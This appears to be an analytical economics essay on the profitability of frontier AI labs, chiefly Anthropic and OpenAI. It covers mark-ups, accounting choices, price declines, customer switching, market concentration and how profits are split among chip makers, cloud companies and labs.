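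All three figures count training and research spending in the quarter it occurs, so a growing training budget makes the quarter look worse, as in Amodei's example. Suppose half of the compute went to training and research, and the accounts had spread each quarter's spending on them evenly over that quarter and the next three. The third quarter's training and research cost would have been about $2.7 billion instead of $4.9 billion, and the reported loss of 3% would have become a profit of about 10%. The improvement comes entirely from growth in training budgets, so if they stopped growing, both methods would soon give the same cost.

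None of the figures subtracts a normal return on capital, so none is an economic profit. How much capital to count is debatable. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so the business had used only about $10 billion. At a cost of capital of 10% a year, the normal return on that $10 billion is $250 million a quarter, or 1.5% of revenue.

But suppliers might not have signed such large contracts with a lab that had no money in reserve, so most of the cash is arguably capital that the business needs. A normal return on the full $141 billion is about $3.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic earned $2.4 billion in interest in nine months, or about $0.8 billion a quarter, so the business would have to earn the other $2.7 billion. The adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion falls just short of that, even though it excludes the cost of stock pay. On this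 stricter view, Anthropic made no economic profit in the third quarter by any of the three measures.

A change in how Anthropic obtains compute will also affect later comparisons. Until recently, it mostly bought computing services from cloud companies and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and accounts for this equipment more like an investment. Under US rules for such leases, part of each payment counts as interest, which is not an operating expense.

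For example, a lab might rent machines for 25 a year and earn 50 a year in revenue from them, so compute costs 50 cents per dollar of revenue. If it instead leases the same machines for five years at 25 a year, and they are worth 100 at the start, its accounts record 20 a year for the use of the machines and an average of 5 a year for interest. Compute expense falls to 40 cents per dollar and the apparent mark-up rises from 2.0 to 2.5, even though the customers and machines are the same. Anyone comparing Anthropic's margins in 2026 and 2028 would have to add the interest back to the cost of compute.

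### The thinner evidence on OpenAI

Much less is public about OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion, its costs at about $34 billion and its operating loss at $20.9 billion. For the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's reported revenue was about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was about $10.9 billion. Its adjusted costs that quarter were therefore about $20.9 billion, or $2.09 for each dollar of revenue.

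Total costs are a poor guide to the mark-up, because it depends on the share spent on serving. OpenAI's third-quarter mark-up was 2.4 if serving took 20% of costs and 1.2 if it took 40%. If serving took more than 48%, OpenAI would have been selling below the cost of serving.

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments in 2026 at about $50 billion, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, which allows a closer comparison with Anthropic. If OpenAI spent that average in the third quarter, its compute cost $1.25 per dollar of revenue, against 58 cents at Anthropic. OpenAI's mark-up would be 0.8 if all of the compute was for serving and 1.6 if half was, compared with 1.7 and 3.4 at Anthropic under the same assumptions. Compute budgets have been rising quickly, so OpenAI probably spent more than the average in the third quarter, which would make its mark-up lower than these estimates.

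The gap does not necessarily mean OpenAI has less power over its paying customers. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, many without paying. If half of the serving compute went to free users, the mark-up on paid use would be twice as high. OpenAI may also be spending a larger share of its compute on training. According to these figures, OpenAI's income was far from covering its costs, whatever its mark-up.

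About 81% of OpenAI's direct costs of sales in 2025 went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. Doubts about the prices charged between a lab and its shareholders are therefore at least as serious for OpenAI as for Anthropic.

The two labs' results are a poor test of the prediction that larger labs have higher mark-ups. Anthropic had more revenue in the third quarter and probably a higher ratio of revenue to compute, as the superstar account predicts. But there are only two companies, the figure for OpenAI's compute is a planned amount for the year, and nobody outside the labs knows how either one divides its compute between training and serving.

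### Errors to guard against

Labs often announce a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October 2026, but its actual revenue over the 12 months to September was about $35 billion. Compute expense over those 12 months was about $22 billion. Dividing the run rate by that expense would give a ratio of 3.7 instead of the correct 1.6. The mistake is easy to make, and the summary at the top of Sacra's own profile lists the $80 billion as revenue for 2026.

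Sales through cloud companies cause a different problem. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue (gross counting) and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. US rules also allow a lab to count only the part it keeps (net counting), depending on its role in the sale. If a customer pays 100, the cloud company keeps 20 and serving costs 40, the lab's revenue is 2.5 times its serving costs under gross counting but only 2 times under net counting.

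| Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Gross revenue ÷ serving cost | 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 |
| Net revenue ÷ serving cost | 80 ÷ 40 = 2.0 |
| Gross revenue ÷ serving cost and cloud company's share | 100 ÷ 60 = 1.67 |

The lab keeps 40 in every case. The second and third ratios are both reasonable, one for the price the lab receives and the other for the price the customer pays. The first is wrong because it counts the cloud company's share as income but not as a cost. Two labs' mark-ups are comparable only if they are calculated the same way. This is also true of operating margins, since a profit of 40 is 40% of gross revenue but 50% of net revenue.

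Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% for the third quarter excludes stock pay, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's reported loss for 2025. Early press figures can also differ from the accounts. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, put the margin at 11% shortly before the amended filing showed 15%.

The largest numbers in the accounts have little to do with selling AI. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, but its operating loss was $1.3 billion. Most of the difference, $94.3 billion, came from changes in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and similar contracts. If investors lend a company $10 billion in return for a fixed number of shares and the share price doubles, the company owes them shares worth $20 billion. The company records the extra $10 billion as a loss, although it pays out no cash and the loss arises only because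 investors think the company is worth more.

The investors record gains instead. Cape Fear Advisors cites a gain of $12.3 billion that Amazon reported in a single quarter, mostly on its Anthropic shares. OpenAI's 2025 accounts have a similar gap, with a net loss of $60.4 billion, almost three times its operating loss. Net losses therefore overstate the cost of running these labs. Anthropic's net loss in 2026 was about $3 for every dollar of sales, while its operating loss was about 4 cents.

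## Measuring whether prices hold and leads last

The same mark-up can lead to a profit or a loss, depending on how soon a rival catches up. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion training a model that it can sell for a year. While the model leads, it brings in $2.25 billion a month and costs $0.75 billion a month to serve, a mark-up of 3. When a rival matches it, the lab has to cut its price, and revenue drops to $1.05 billion a month at the same serving cost, a mark-up of 1.4. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

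| Rival catches up after | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue minus serving cost while leading | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Revenue minus serving cost afterwards | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Result for the year | +1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

The lab's accounts for the first month look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an outsider has to track over time the price of a given quality of output, the premium for the best model, how long followers take to catch up, customers' willingness to switch, and which lab leads.

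### How fast prices fall

Labs seldom cut the price of an existing model. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected prices for several hundred models from July 2023 to December 2025. Their main source was OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many labs' models through one connection. Closed models, which customers can use only through the creator or its partners, changed price in 0.9% of weeks, weighted by use. New versions usually arrived at about the same price as the old ones. The average price per million tokens stayed fairly steady through 2025, at about $1 for text a model reads and $2 to $4 for text it writes.

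But customers were getting better models for that money, so the quality-adjusted price (the price of output of a fixed quality) fell steeply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report Epoch AI's estimate, which uses five benchmarks in maths, science and games such as chess. For each benchmark, Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

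The OECD finds a much slower decline. Its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. At Epoch AI's rate, prices would have fallen more than 300-fold in that time. Epoch AI tracks whichever model is cheapest at a given score, but few customers switch every time a cheaper one appears. The OECD's index covers language models in general, so it is probably closer to the price decline a typical customer sees.

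Estimates also vary by task, so no single rate describes the whole market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

Prices per token can mislead even when the quality is the same. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens. If the price per million tokens drops from $3 to $2 but the text takes 30% more tokens, the customer's cost falls by 13%, not 33%. Agents, which work through a task in many steps, add to the problem because they use far more tokens per task. The OECD warns that the cost of using AI could rise for this reason even as token prices fall.

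### Anthropic's $600 million

Nolan reports that Anthropic cut prices on new models and gave discounts, which the company said reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, the same usage would have brought in $17.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion, so average prices fell by about 3.4% from the second quarter. By comparison, the cost of a given benchmark score falls by 47% in a typical quarter.

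Both figures can be right, because customers mostly moved to better models instead of paying less for the same quality. They may also have needed fewer tokens. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports a saving that token price lists don't show. If the newer model saves money by using fewer tokens, it also costs Anthropic less to serve, so the mark-up doesn't have to fall.

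A 3.4% price cut is small, but it comes straight out of profit. Adding back the $600 million would raise Anthropic's third-quarter adjusted operating margin from 15% to about 18%, close to the second quarter's 19%. This assumes that lower prices brought in no extra business, which is unlikely, so the true loss of revenue was probably smaller than $600 million.

### Do serving costs fall as fast as prices?

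Falling prices are a sign of competition only if they fall faster than the cost of serving the model. Suppose a task costs the customer $10 and the lab $4, so the price is 2.5 times the cost. A year later, the price has fallen 13-fold to $0.77.

| Fall in serving cost | New serving cost | New mark-up |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | $0.50 | 1.5 |
| 13-fold | $0.31 | 2.5 |
| 20-fold | $0.20 | 3.8 |

The customer sees the same enormous price cut in every row, but only in the first has competition reduced the mark-up.

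Labs do not publish their serving costs per task. Better hardware explains some of the fall in prices, but probably not much. A data summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work. The rest of a 13-fold fall must come from cheaper chips, more efficient models and software, or lower mark-ups.

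Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that a lab can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. The slowdown fits that explanation, but it would also appear if engineers found the easiest savings first.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that, at least for that lab, prices fell mainly because costs did. Serving its models appears to take a smaller share of its revenue than in 2025, so its average mark-up seems to have held or risen while the price of a given quality fell sharply. This is some evidence for the superstar account, although it covers less than two years.

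### The premium for the best model

In September 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for its most capable generally available model, Claude Fable 5.1. AllMind lists Anthropic's mid-range model, Sonnet 5, at $2 and $10. Customers were therefore willing to pay five times as much per token for the better model. Some of that premium covers a higher serving cost, since more capable models usually need more computing per token.

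Comparing labs is harder, because their models differ in several ways at once. Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models with their scores on an index that combines eight benchmarks. On average, a model that scored one point higher cost about 4% more, and one that scored ten points higher cost almost 50% more.

Whether a model was open-weight mattered far more. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so any company with enough chips can run the models and sell access. Demirer and colleagues found that these models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same score.

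The closed labs' mark-up probably explains only part of that gap. Many companies host the same open-weight models, so competition should push the prices of those models towards the cost of serving them. If closed models cost no more to serve than open-weight models with the same score, the labs' mark-ups would be at least eight. Under the assumptions tried earlier, Anthropic's accounts imply a mark-up between 1.7 and 4.3, so closed models probably do cost more to serve. They may also be better in ways that the benchmarks miss, or come with support and privacy terms that businesses value.

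Much of the demand can be met without the best model. In December 2025, the best model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7 on the benchmark index, but nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. A technical lead is therefore worth most in programming and similar work, and a lab cannot expect to earn the premium on everything it sells.

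### How long followers take to catch up

The simplest way to measure a follower's delay is to record the time between one lab's model first reaching a score and a rival's model matching it. In Demirer and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each held the top score for about a year. From April 2024, Anthropic and Google also led at times, and the lead changed more often and by smaller margins.

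Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts open-weight models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card a year or less behind the leading models. Data centres can run much larger open-weight models, which presumably trail by less.

However, a follower can take customers without matching the best model if it offers nearly the same quality for much less. The OECD accounts for this with its AI Economic Frontier, which plots the quality and token price of the language models on sale each month and keeps the cheapest model at each level of quality. The resulting line shows the best performance available at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on the line rose from two to eight, and they include both large technology companies and newer specialists from the United States and China.

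Places on the line pass from one lab to another every few months, so leadership is much more contested on this measure than it would be if one lab were ahead at everything. But the line uses token prices, which can make a wordy model look cheaper than it is. If a model priced at $1 per million tokens needs three million tokens for a task, the task costs $3. A model priced at $2 per million that needs only one million tokens does the same task for $2.

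In November 2026, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's general capabilities index were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both labs were already leaders in 2024. So eight developers can each offer the best value at some price, while mostly two or three still compete for the highest score.

### Do customers switch?

Demirer and colleagues tested this by following usage on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after major launches. They compared each new model with the five most popular models at the time. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose. Usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, had launched a few weeks earlier without visibly taking usage from other popular models.

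The launches suggest that customers see real differences between labs, which gives each lab some power over its prices. If the labs' models were interchangeable, a better Claude should have taken customers from Google and OpenAI straight away. But 20 days may be too short for a business to test a new model and move its work. The method also cannot separate the effect of a launch from the effects of other events in the same weeks.

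Over longer periods, the labs' positions changed a lot. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's rose above 40% by mid-year, and xAI made large gains after August. Not all of these changes came from customers switching labs, because in a market growing this quickly, a lab can lose share when new customers go elsewhere, even if its existing customers stay.

The proportion of business customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of the firms using more than one still gave over 90% of their usage to a single model, and Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting with the others. Heavy use of one model doesn't prove loyalty, because a firm that moves all its work to a new supplier every six months would look the same in most months. Azure also sold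 mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so its data provide little evidence about moves between labs.

OpenRouter has the opposite bias. Its users chose a service that makes switching easy, many of them are start-ups, and programming makes up almost half of recent usage. Large companies with long approval processes probably switch less.

### What the elasticity estimate can and cannot show

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A high elasticity limits the mark-up a seller can charge. Demirer and colleagues could not estimate it well for competing labs, because better models have both higher prices and more users. They looked instead at companies that host the same open-weight model:

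1. For each day, they recorded each host's price and the number of tokens it served.
2. They removed differences in the model's overall popularity that day and in each host's usual level of business.
3. They adjusted for speed, delay and the amount of text the host could accept at once.
4. They measured how usage varied with the remaining differences in price.

The estimate is 1.11, so a host that charges 10% less serves about 11% more tokens. Without adjustments for the model and host, the estimate is 0.55.

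Even an elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for an identical product. A seller that maximises profit sets its price at e ÷ (e − 1) times its marginal cost, where e is the elasticity it faces. At 1.11, the price would be about ten times marginal cost, which is implausible for companies that compete to host the same free model. The estimate is probably low because customers take longer than a day to react to a price change. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. These problems make it unsuitable for calculating a lab's mark-up.

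Cheaper tokens increase total spending only if the price elasticity of demand for the whole market is above 1. Customers can switch hosts more easily than they can find new uses for AI, so the market's elasticity must be lower than that of individual hosts. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect a price cut to reduce total spending in the short run. Spending may rise over several years, since companies need time to find uses for cheaper AI, and usage has grown enormously while prices have fallen.

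### Concentration depends on what is counted

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a concentration index of about 1,150 for the use of leading models, equivalent to almost nine equal firms. US authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. The index is the sum of squared market shares, so a value of 1,150 means no firm has more than about 34% of the market. The result depends on the period and market measured. When Anthropic had half of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025, its share alone contributed 2,500.

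Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter varies widely depending on whether it is measured by models listed, tokens processed or money spent. By December 2025, they made up two-thirds of all the models ever listed there (434 of 651) but processed only about 25% of the tokens, down from 45% in August. If they cost 87% to 90% less per token than closed models, they received only 3% to 4% of the spending. Even if they processed two-thirds of the tokens, they would receive only about a sixth of the spending at a tenth of the price.

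| What to count | Question it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Models released | How many organisations can build a model? | A model that nobody uses counts as much as the most popular one |
| Tokens | Whose models do the work? | A cheap token counts as much as an expensive one |
| Revenue | Who has the sales to pay for the next model? | Labs may count sales through cloud companies differently |
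| Revenue minus serving cost | Who has money left for training and profit? | Labs do not publish the serving cost |

A count of models will almost always make the market look competitive. OpenRouter listed models from 85 creators, and if each had released the same number of models, the concentration index would be about 120. Google and the Chinese developer Qwen had each released over 50 models by mid-2025, so the actual index is higher, but probably still in the hundreds. Revenue is the best published measure for a claim about profit.

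The index also depends on how the market is defined. Demirer and colleagues found that it was higher within most types of use than on OpenRouter as a whole. It was between 3,000 and 5,000 in programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 in translation. Yet translation customers paid only about $0.17 per million tokens read, among the lowest prices of any type of use. A firm with most of a market cannot charge much if customers have cheap alternatives that are good enough.

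Surveys of spending give another result. AllMind cites a November 2025 survey of 495 US business decision-makers that put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40%, and its share in coding at 54%. The survey came from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and leaves out consumers, who buy many OpenAI subscriptions.

### A concentrated market with a new leader

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion. Anthropic's was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Peterson's *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026). OpenAI therefore had 74% of the two labs' combined revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, its share was 37%, with revenue of about $10 billion to Anthropic's $17.0 billion.

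| | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's share | 74% | 37% |
| Anthropic's share | 26% | 63% |
| Concentration index for the two labs | 6,150 | 5,340 |

The index hardly moved, although the leader changed. If the two labs swapped their 37% and 63% shares every year, the index would stay at 5,340 even though neither lab kept its lead for more than a year. The index cannot fall below 5,000 with only two firms.

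The change was also quick. OpenAI reported revenue of about $2 billion a month in March 2026, which would put it ahead of Anthropic's $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Anthropic probably took the lead during the second quarter.

Peterson warns that the labs may count sales through cloud companies differently, but this matters little here. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue excluded a hypothetical $1.4 billion kept by cloud marketplaces, OpenAI's share would rise only to 39%. A more serious limitation is that the data cover only two labs. Google publishes no comparable figure for its models, and it could be gaining on both.

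A change of leader within a year is evidence against a market that locks in whoever gets ahead first. It does not rule out winner-takes-most, because Anthropic might keep the lead it has just taken. The two labs might also keep trading the lead while both stay far ahead of everyone else. Each could then be very profitable for a long time, unless training costs used up the money.

The same distinction applies to models and labs. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. But in programming, Anthropic kept the lead for months as Claude 3.5 gave way to Claude 3.7, then to Claude 4 and 4.5. Counting only model turnover would make the labs' positions look less secure than they are.

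### What shortens a lead

When a new model comes out, competitors learn that a capability is possible and can begin imitating it by studying how the model behaves. They can also copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger model's answers. For example, if a leading model can solve difficult accounting problems, a follower can send it thousands of them and use the solutions as training examples. The follower pays for the answers and a relatively small training run, but avoids much of the cost of discovering how to produce such answers.

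Distillation works best for skills that the examples cover, so the copy may fail on unfamiliar problems. It is hard to measure how much distillation shortens leads, because followers have good reason not to disclose that they use it.

Once a competitor matches a capability, open weights make its price fall faster. A closed lab that catches up gives customers a second seller, but if it publishes its weights, other companies can host the model and customers may soon have 20 sellers. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and at least ten companies each offered 14 of the open-weight models. The hosts charged different prices, partly because some were faster, but they changed their prices much more often than sellers of closed models did.

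Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks this threat is smaller than it appears, because the leading labs' own models are also getting cheaper at each level of performance. The science benchmark supports him, since OpenAI made both the 30-cent model and its far cheaper successor. A lab can therefore keep customers who want last year's quality by selling them a small, efficient model of its own, though at a lower price than they paid last year.

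### What could make a lead last longer

A lab could extend a short lead by releasing each new model before rivals match its previous one, as Anthropic did for a time in programming, but it would have to pay to train each one. AI that speeds up AI research might make this easier, but only if it helps the leader more than its rivals.

The OECD lists several other ways today's competition could fade. Scarce chips, electricity or skilled staff could keep followers from training comparable models. A company that owns data centres and office software could favour its own model or sell the three as a package. Applications can also lock in customers who would otherwise change models. As agents gain access to more of a company's systems, security checks could make switching slower and more expensive, which would favour suppliers the company has already approved.

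Labs can also restrict access to their best models. The OECD is concerned that selective access could favour large companies in fields such as finance and cybersecurity. Restricting access could also protect a lab's technical lead, since rivals need access to a model to distil it. But a lab that sells its best model to only a few customers gives up revenue that could pay for the next one, and rivals may reach the same capability without copying the model.

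## Dividing the gains among chip makers, cloud companies, labs and customers

A lab can stay ahead of its rivals and still earn little if other companies control what customers need to use its models. Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, explains why this happens to inventors. An invention seldom earns money unless someone manufactures it, sells it and supports its users, and Teece calls the means of doing so complementary assets. If rivals can easily copy the invention, the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to obtain.

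Royal Crown was the first company to sell cola in a can and the first to sell diet cola. Coca-Cola and Pepsi, with their much larger distribution networks, copied both almost at once, and Royal Crown gained little. EMI's trouble with the CT scanner may have a similar explanation. Hospitals needed training and servicing as well as a machine, and established medical equipment suppliers could provide both more easily than EMI, which was known for its records. EMI left the scanner business within eight years of entering the US market, while some later entrants kept making money.

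A complementary asset brings its owner this kind of profit only if it is specialised. The inventor of a running shoe can hire almost any shoe factory, so no factory can demand a large share of the profit. Complementary assets also become more important once companies in a young industry stop competing over designs, settle on one, and start competing on price and scale. Labs already build their models in broadly similar ways, which suggests that AI has reached that point.

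| Layer | Scarce asset | What could make it less scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Advanced chip designs and factory capacity | New factories, or chips designed by cloud companies |
| Cloud companies | Data centres with a power supply, and existing contracts with businesses | More building |
| Labs | The best model, and people who can build the next one | A rival's model or a good open-weight one |
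| Application makers | Users' habits, and connections to their files | The labs' own applications |
| Customers | Their own records, and the authority to change how staff work | Competitors that reorganise sooner |

Chip factory capacity is currently the scarcest asset. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate that in 2025 AI chips took up 9% of the output of one of the most advanced processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. That share is projected to reach 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027.

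Garicano and Saa-Requejo add that TSMC and Nvidia ration their output instead of raising prices until demand matches supply, because the two companies want the market to grow. They conclude that the profits go to chip makers. But a price below the market-clearing level also leaves some of the gain with buyers. If a cloud company pays $30,000 for a chip that would sell for $50,000 on the open market, it keeps the $20,000 difference.

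### Why general inventions pay their owners badly

Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, extends the argument to technologies with uses in many industries, including AI. He thinks the pioneers of such technologies can usually keep a tiny fraction of the value, partly because no single company has the skills to apply the technology everywhere. Other companies have to do much of that work, and they know the inventor cannot credibly threaten to do it without them.

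His example is Pilkington, a British family firm that introduced a new way of making flat glass in 1959. By 1974 the process had cut production costs by about 75%. Pilkington had strong patents, yet it licensed the process for only 6% of the licensees' revenue. If the old process cost $100 and the new one $25, a manufacturer that sold the glass for $40 would pay Pilkington $2.40, or about 3% of the $75 saving.

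AI labs have one advantage over Pilkington, which is that they sell answers from models they run themselves, so a customer cannot take over the process and stop paying. But Pilkington had little competition from other inventors, while a lab's customers can usually buy a similar model elsewhere.

### Profits along the chain in one quarter

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. The table compares these figures with the two labs' results for July to September 2026. The cloud figures come from the companies' earnings reports for July to September 2025, so they are a better guide to profit margins than to current size. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

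| | Revenue | Profit | Profit margin | Measure of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2026 | 115.8 | 65.3 | 56% | Net income |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | 33.0 | 11.4 | 35% | Operating |
| Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud, 2025 | 30.9 | 13.4 | 43% | Operating |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | 15.2 | 3.6 | 24% | Operating |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% | Operating |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about 10 | about −10.9 | about −109% | Adjusted operating |

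Some of these profit figures are net income, which is measured after tax and can include investment gains, while others are operating profit, which is measured before tax and excludes those gains. The cloud divisions also do a lot of business unrelated to AI, such as storing files and running websites. These differences are too small to change the ranking of chip makers and labs. Nvidia's profit was more than twice the two labs' combined revenue, and even Anthropic's adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion was less than 4% of Nvidia's. The three cloud divisions' combined profit was $28.4 billion, and twice that amount would still have been less than Nvidia's profit.

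On these figures, the labs' share of the chain's total profit, one of the three measures of an outsized share, was zero or negative, though that total is hard to calculate.

### Counting the same money twice

Suppose a law firm pays an application maker $100. The application maker pays a lab $40, the lab pays a cloud company $25, and the cloud company spends $15 on chips. The four suppliers report total revenue of $180, although the law firm paid only $100. Adding up revenue therefore exaggerates the size of the industry. Adding up operating profits avoids this double counting, because each company first subtracts what it pays its suppliers.

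Shareholdings can cause double counting again. If a cloud company owns 20% of a lab that makes a $10 billion profit, it may record $2 billion of that profit as its own. Adding the two companies' net incomes would then count the $2 billion twice. Gains in the value of the shares are even more misleading, because the cloud company records a profit now based on what investors expect the lab to earn in future. Amazon's gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mostly on Anthropic shares, was about as large as its cloud division's operating profit in the table.

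Cloud companies' ownership stakes in labs also affect how the two bargain. Sacra reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus discloses a hosting commitment of at least $121.3 billion with Google, which is also an investor. If a supplier owns 20% of a lab and raises the lab's annual bill by $10 billion, it gains $10 billion as a supplier and loses $2 billion as a shareholder. It still has a strong reason to raise the price, but a weaker one than an independent supplier would have.

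### Why a building boom flatters suppliers

A chip maker records its profit when it sells a chip, while the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip. In a building boom, chip makers therefore report high profits before anyone knows whether final customers will pay enough to justify the purchases.

In a simple example, a cloud company pays $60 billion for chips that cost $20 billion to make and last five years. It rents them to a lab for $18 billion a year. Each year, the lab receives $25 billion from its customers and has $7 billion in other costs. Nobody buys more chips after the first year.

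| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final customers pay | 25 | 25 | 125 |
| Chip maker's profit | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Cloud company's profit | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Lab's profit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain's total profit | 46 | 6 | 70 |

In the first year, the companies in the chain together report almost twice as much profit as final customers pay. The reporting is honest, but if the lab's customers left after two years, the cloud company would have received only $36 billion for chips that cost it $60 billion, a loss of $24 billion. The chip maker would still have its $40 billion. If the chips wore out or became obsolete after three years, their cost would be $20 billion a year, turning the cloud company's yearly profit of $6 billion into a $2 billion loss.

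Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that analysts expect the four largest cloud and internet companies to spend $665 billion on capital investment in 2026. If all of it went on equipment that lasts five years, it would add $133 billion a year to their costs until the end of the decade. The building boom probably makes the cloud companies' current profits look better than their long-term returns. Customers have mostly paid for the chips behind Nvidia's profits, but those profits would fall quickly if building slowed.

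### Two views of the labs' future

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the labs to keep facing powerful suppliers and customers who can leave. They argue that cheap open-weight models limit what labs can charge. When they wrote, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

A price gap that large also shows that the limit can be loose. A customer will pay for the better model as long as the improvement is worth more than the difference in price. On a job that takes a million tokens, paying an extra $23.85 makes sense if the better model saves a programmer $40 of work, but not if it saves a clerk $5. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think most work is closer to the clerk's case, because a better model does not remove legal and managerial obstacles. The United States spent $27 billion on a programme to digitise hospital records,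 yet more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day completing them.

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, agree that selling access to a model is a poor business in the long run. They start from the Bertrand paradox, in which even two sellers of an identical product undercut each other until price equals marginal cost, leaving nothing to pay for training. They think AI models are unusually close to this case because the leading models are similar, customers can compare them on public benchmarks and switching is easy.

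Narayanan and Kapur also looked at railways, electricity, telecommunications, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and airlines. Builders in most of these industries earned thin margins, and airlines typically keep only 2% to 4% of revenue after all costs. The exceptions are cloud computing, where customers find it costly to leave, and TSMC, which has little competition in advanced chips. Early profits were a poor guide to later ones. American railways earned an estimated 15% a year up to 1860, but many went bankrupt later, after supply had caught up with demand. Narayanan and Kapur expect today's shortage of compute to end in the same way, which would weaken chip makers as well as labs. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar instead blames mainly regulation for the low profits of railways and telephone companies.

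One of their calculations is too pessimistic. It assumes that companies must recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment within five years from a net margin of 5%, which would require annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. But net margin is what remains after subtracting the yearly cost of buildings and chips, so it already allows for recovering the investment. Suppose an industry has revenue of $2 trillion a year and spreads the cost of $4 trillion of equipment over five years, at $0.8 trillion a year. If its other costs are $1.1 trillion a year, its net margin is 5%. Over five years, its revenue exceeds those other costs by $4.5 trillion, which is enough to recover the investment. The required revenue is still enormous, but far less than a quarter of the world economy.

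Narayanan and Kapur disagree with Garicano and Saa-Requejo about whether labs will remain sellers of models. They think labs can earn lasting profits by moving into applications, which are harder to replace than models. A customer of an application such as Claude Code builds up instructions, documents and working habits around it. An agent that works with every team in a company could become harder to replace than the company's current software, because it would learn things that nobody had written down. Labs could eventually charge for results instead of tokens, for instance with a fee for each customer complaint resolved.

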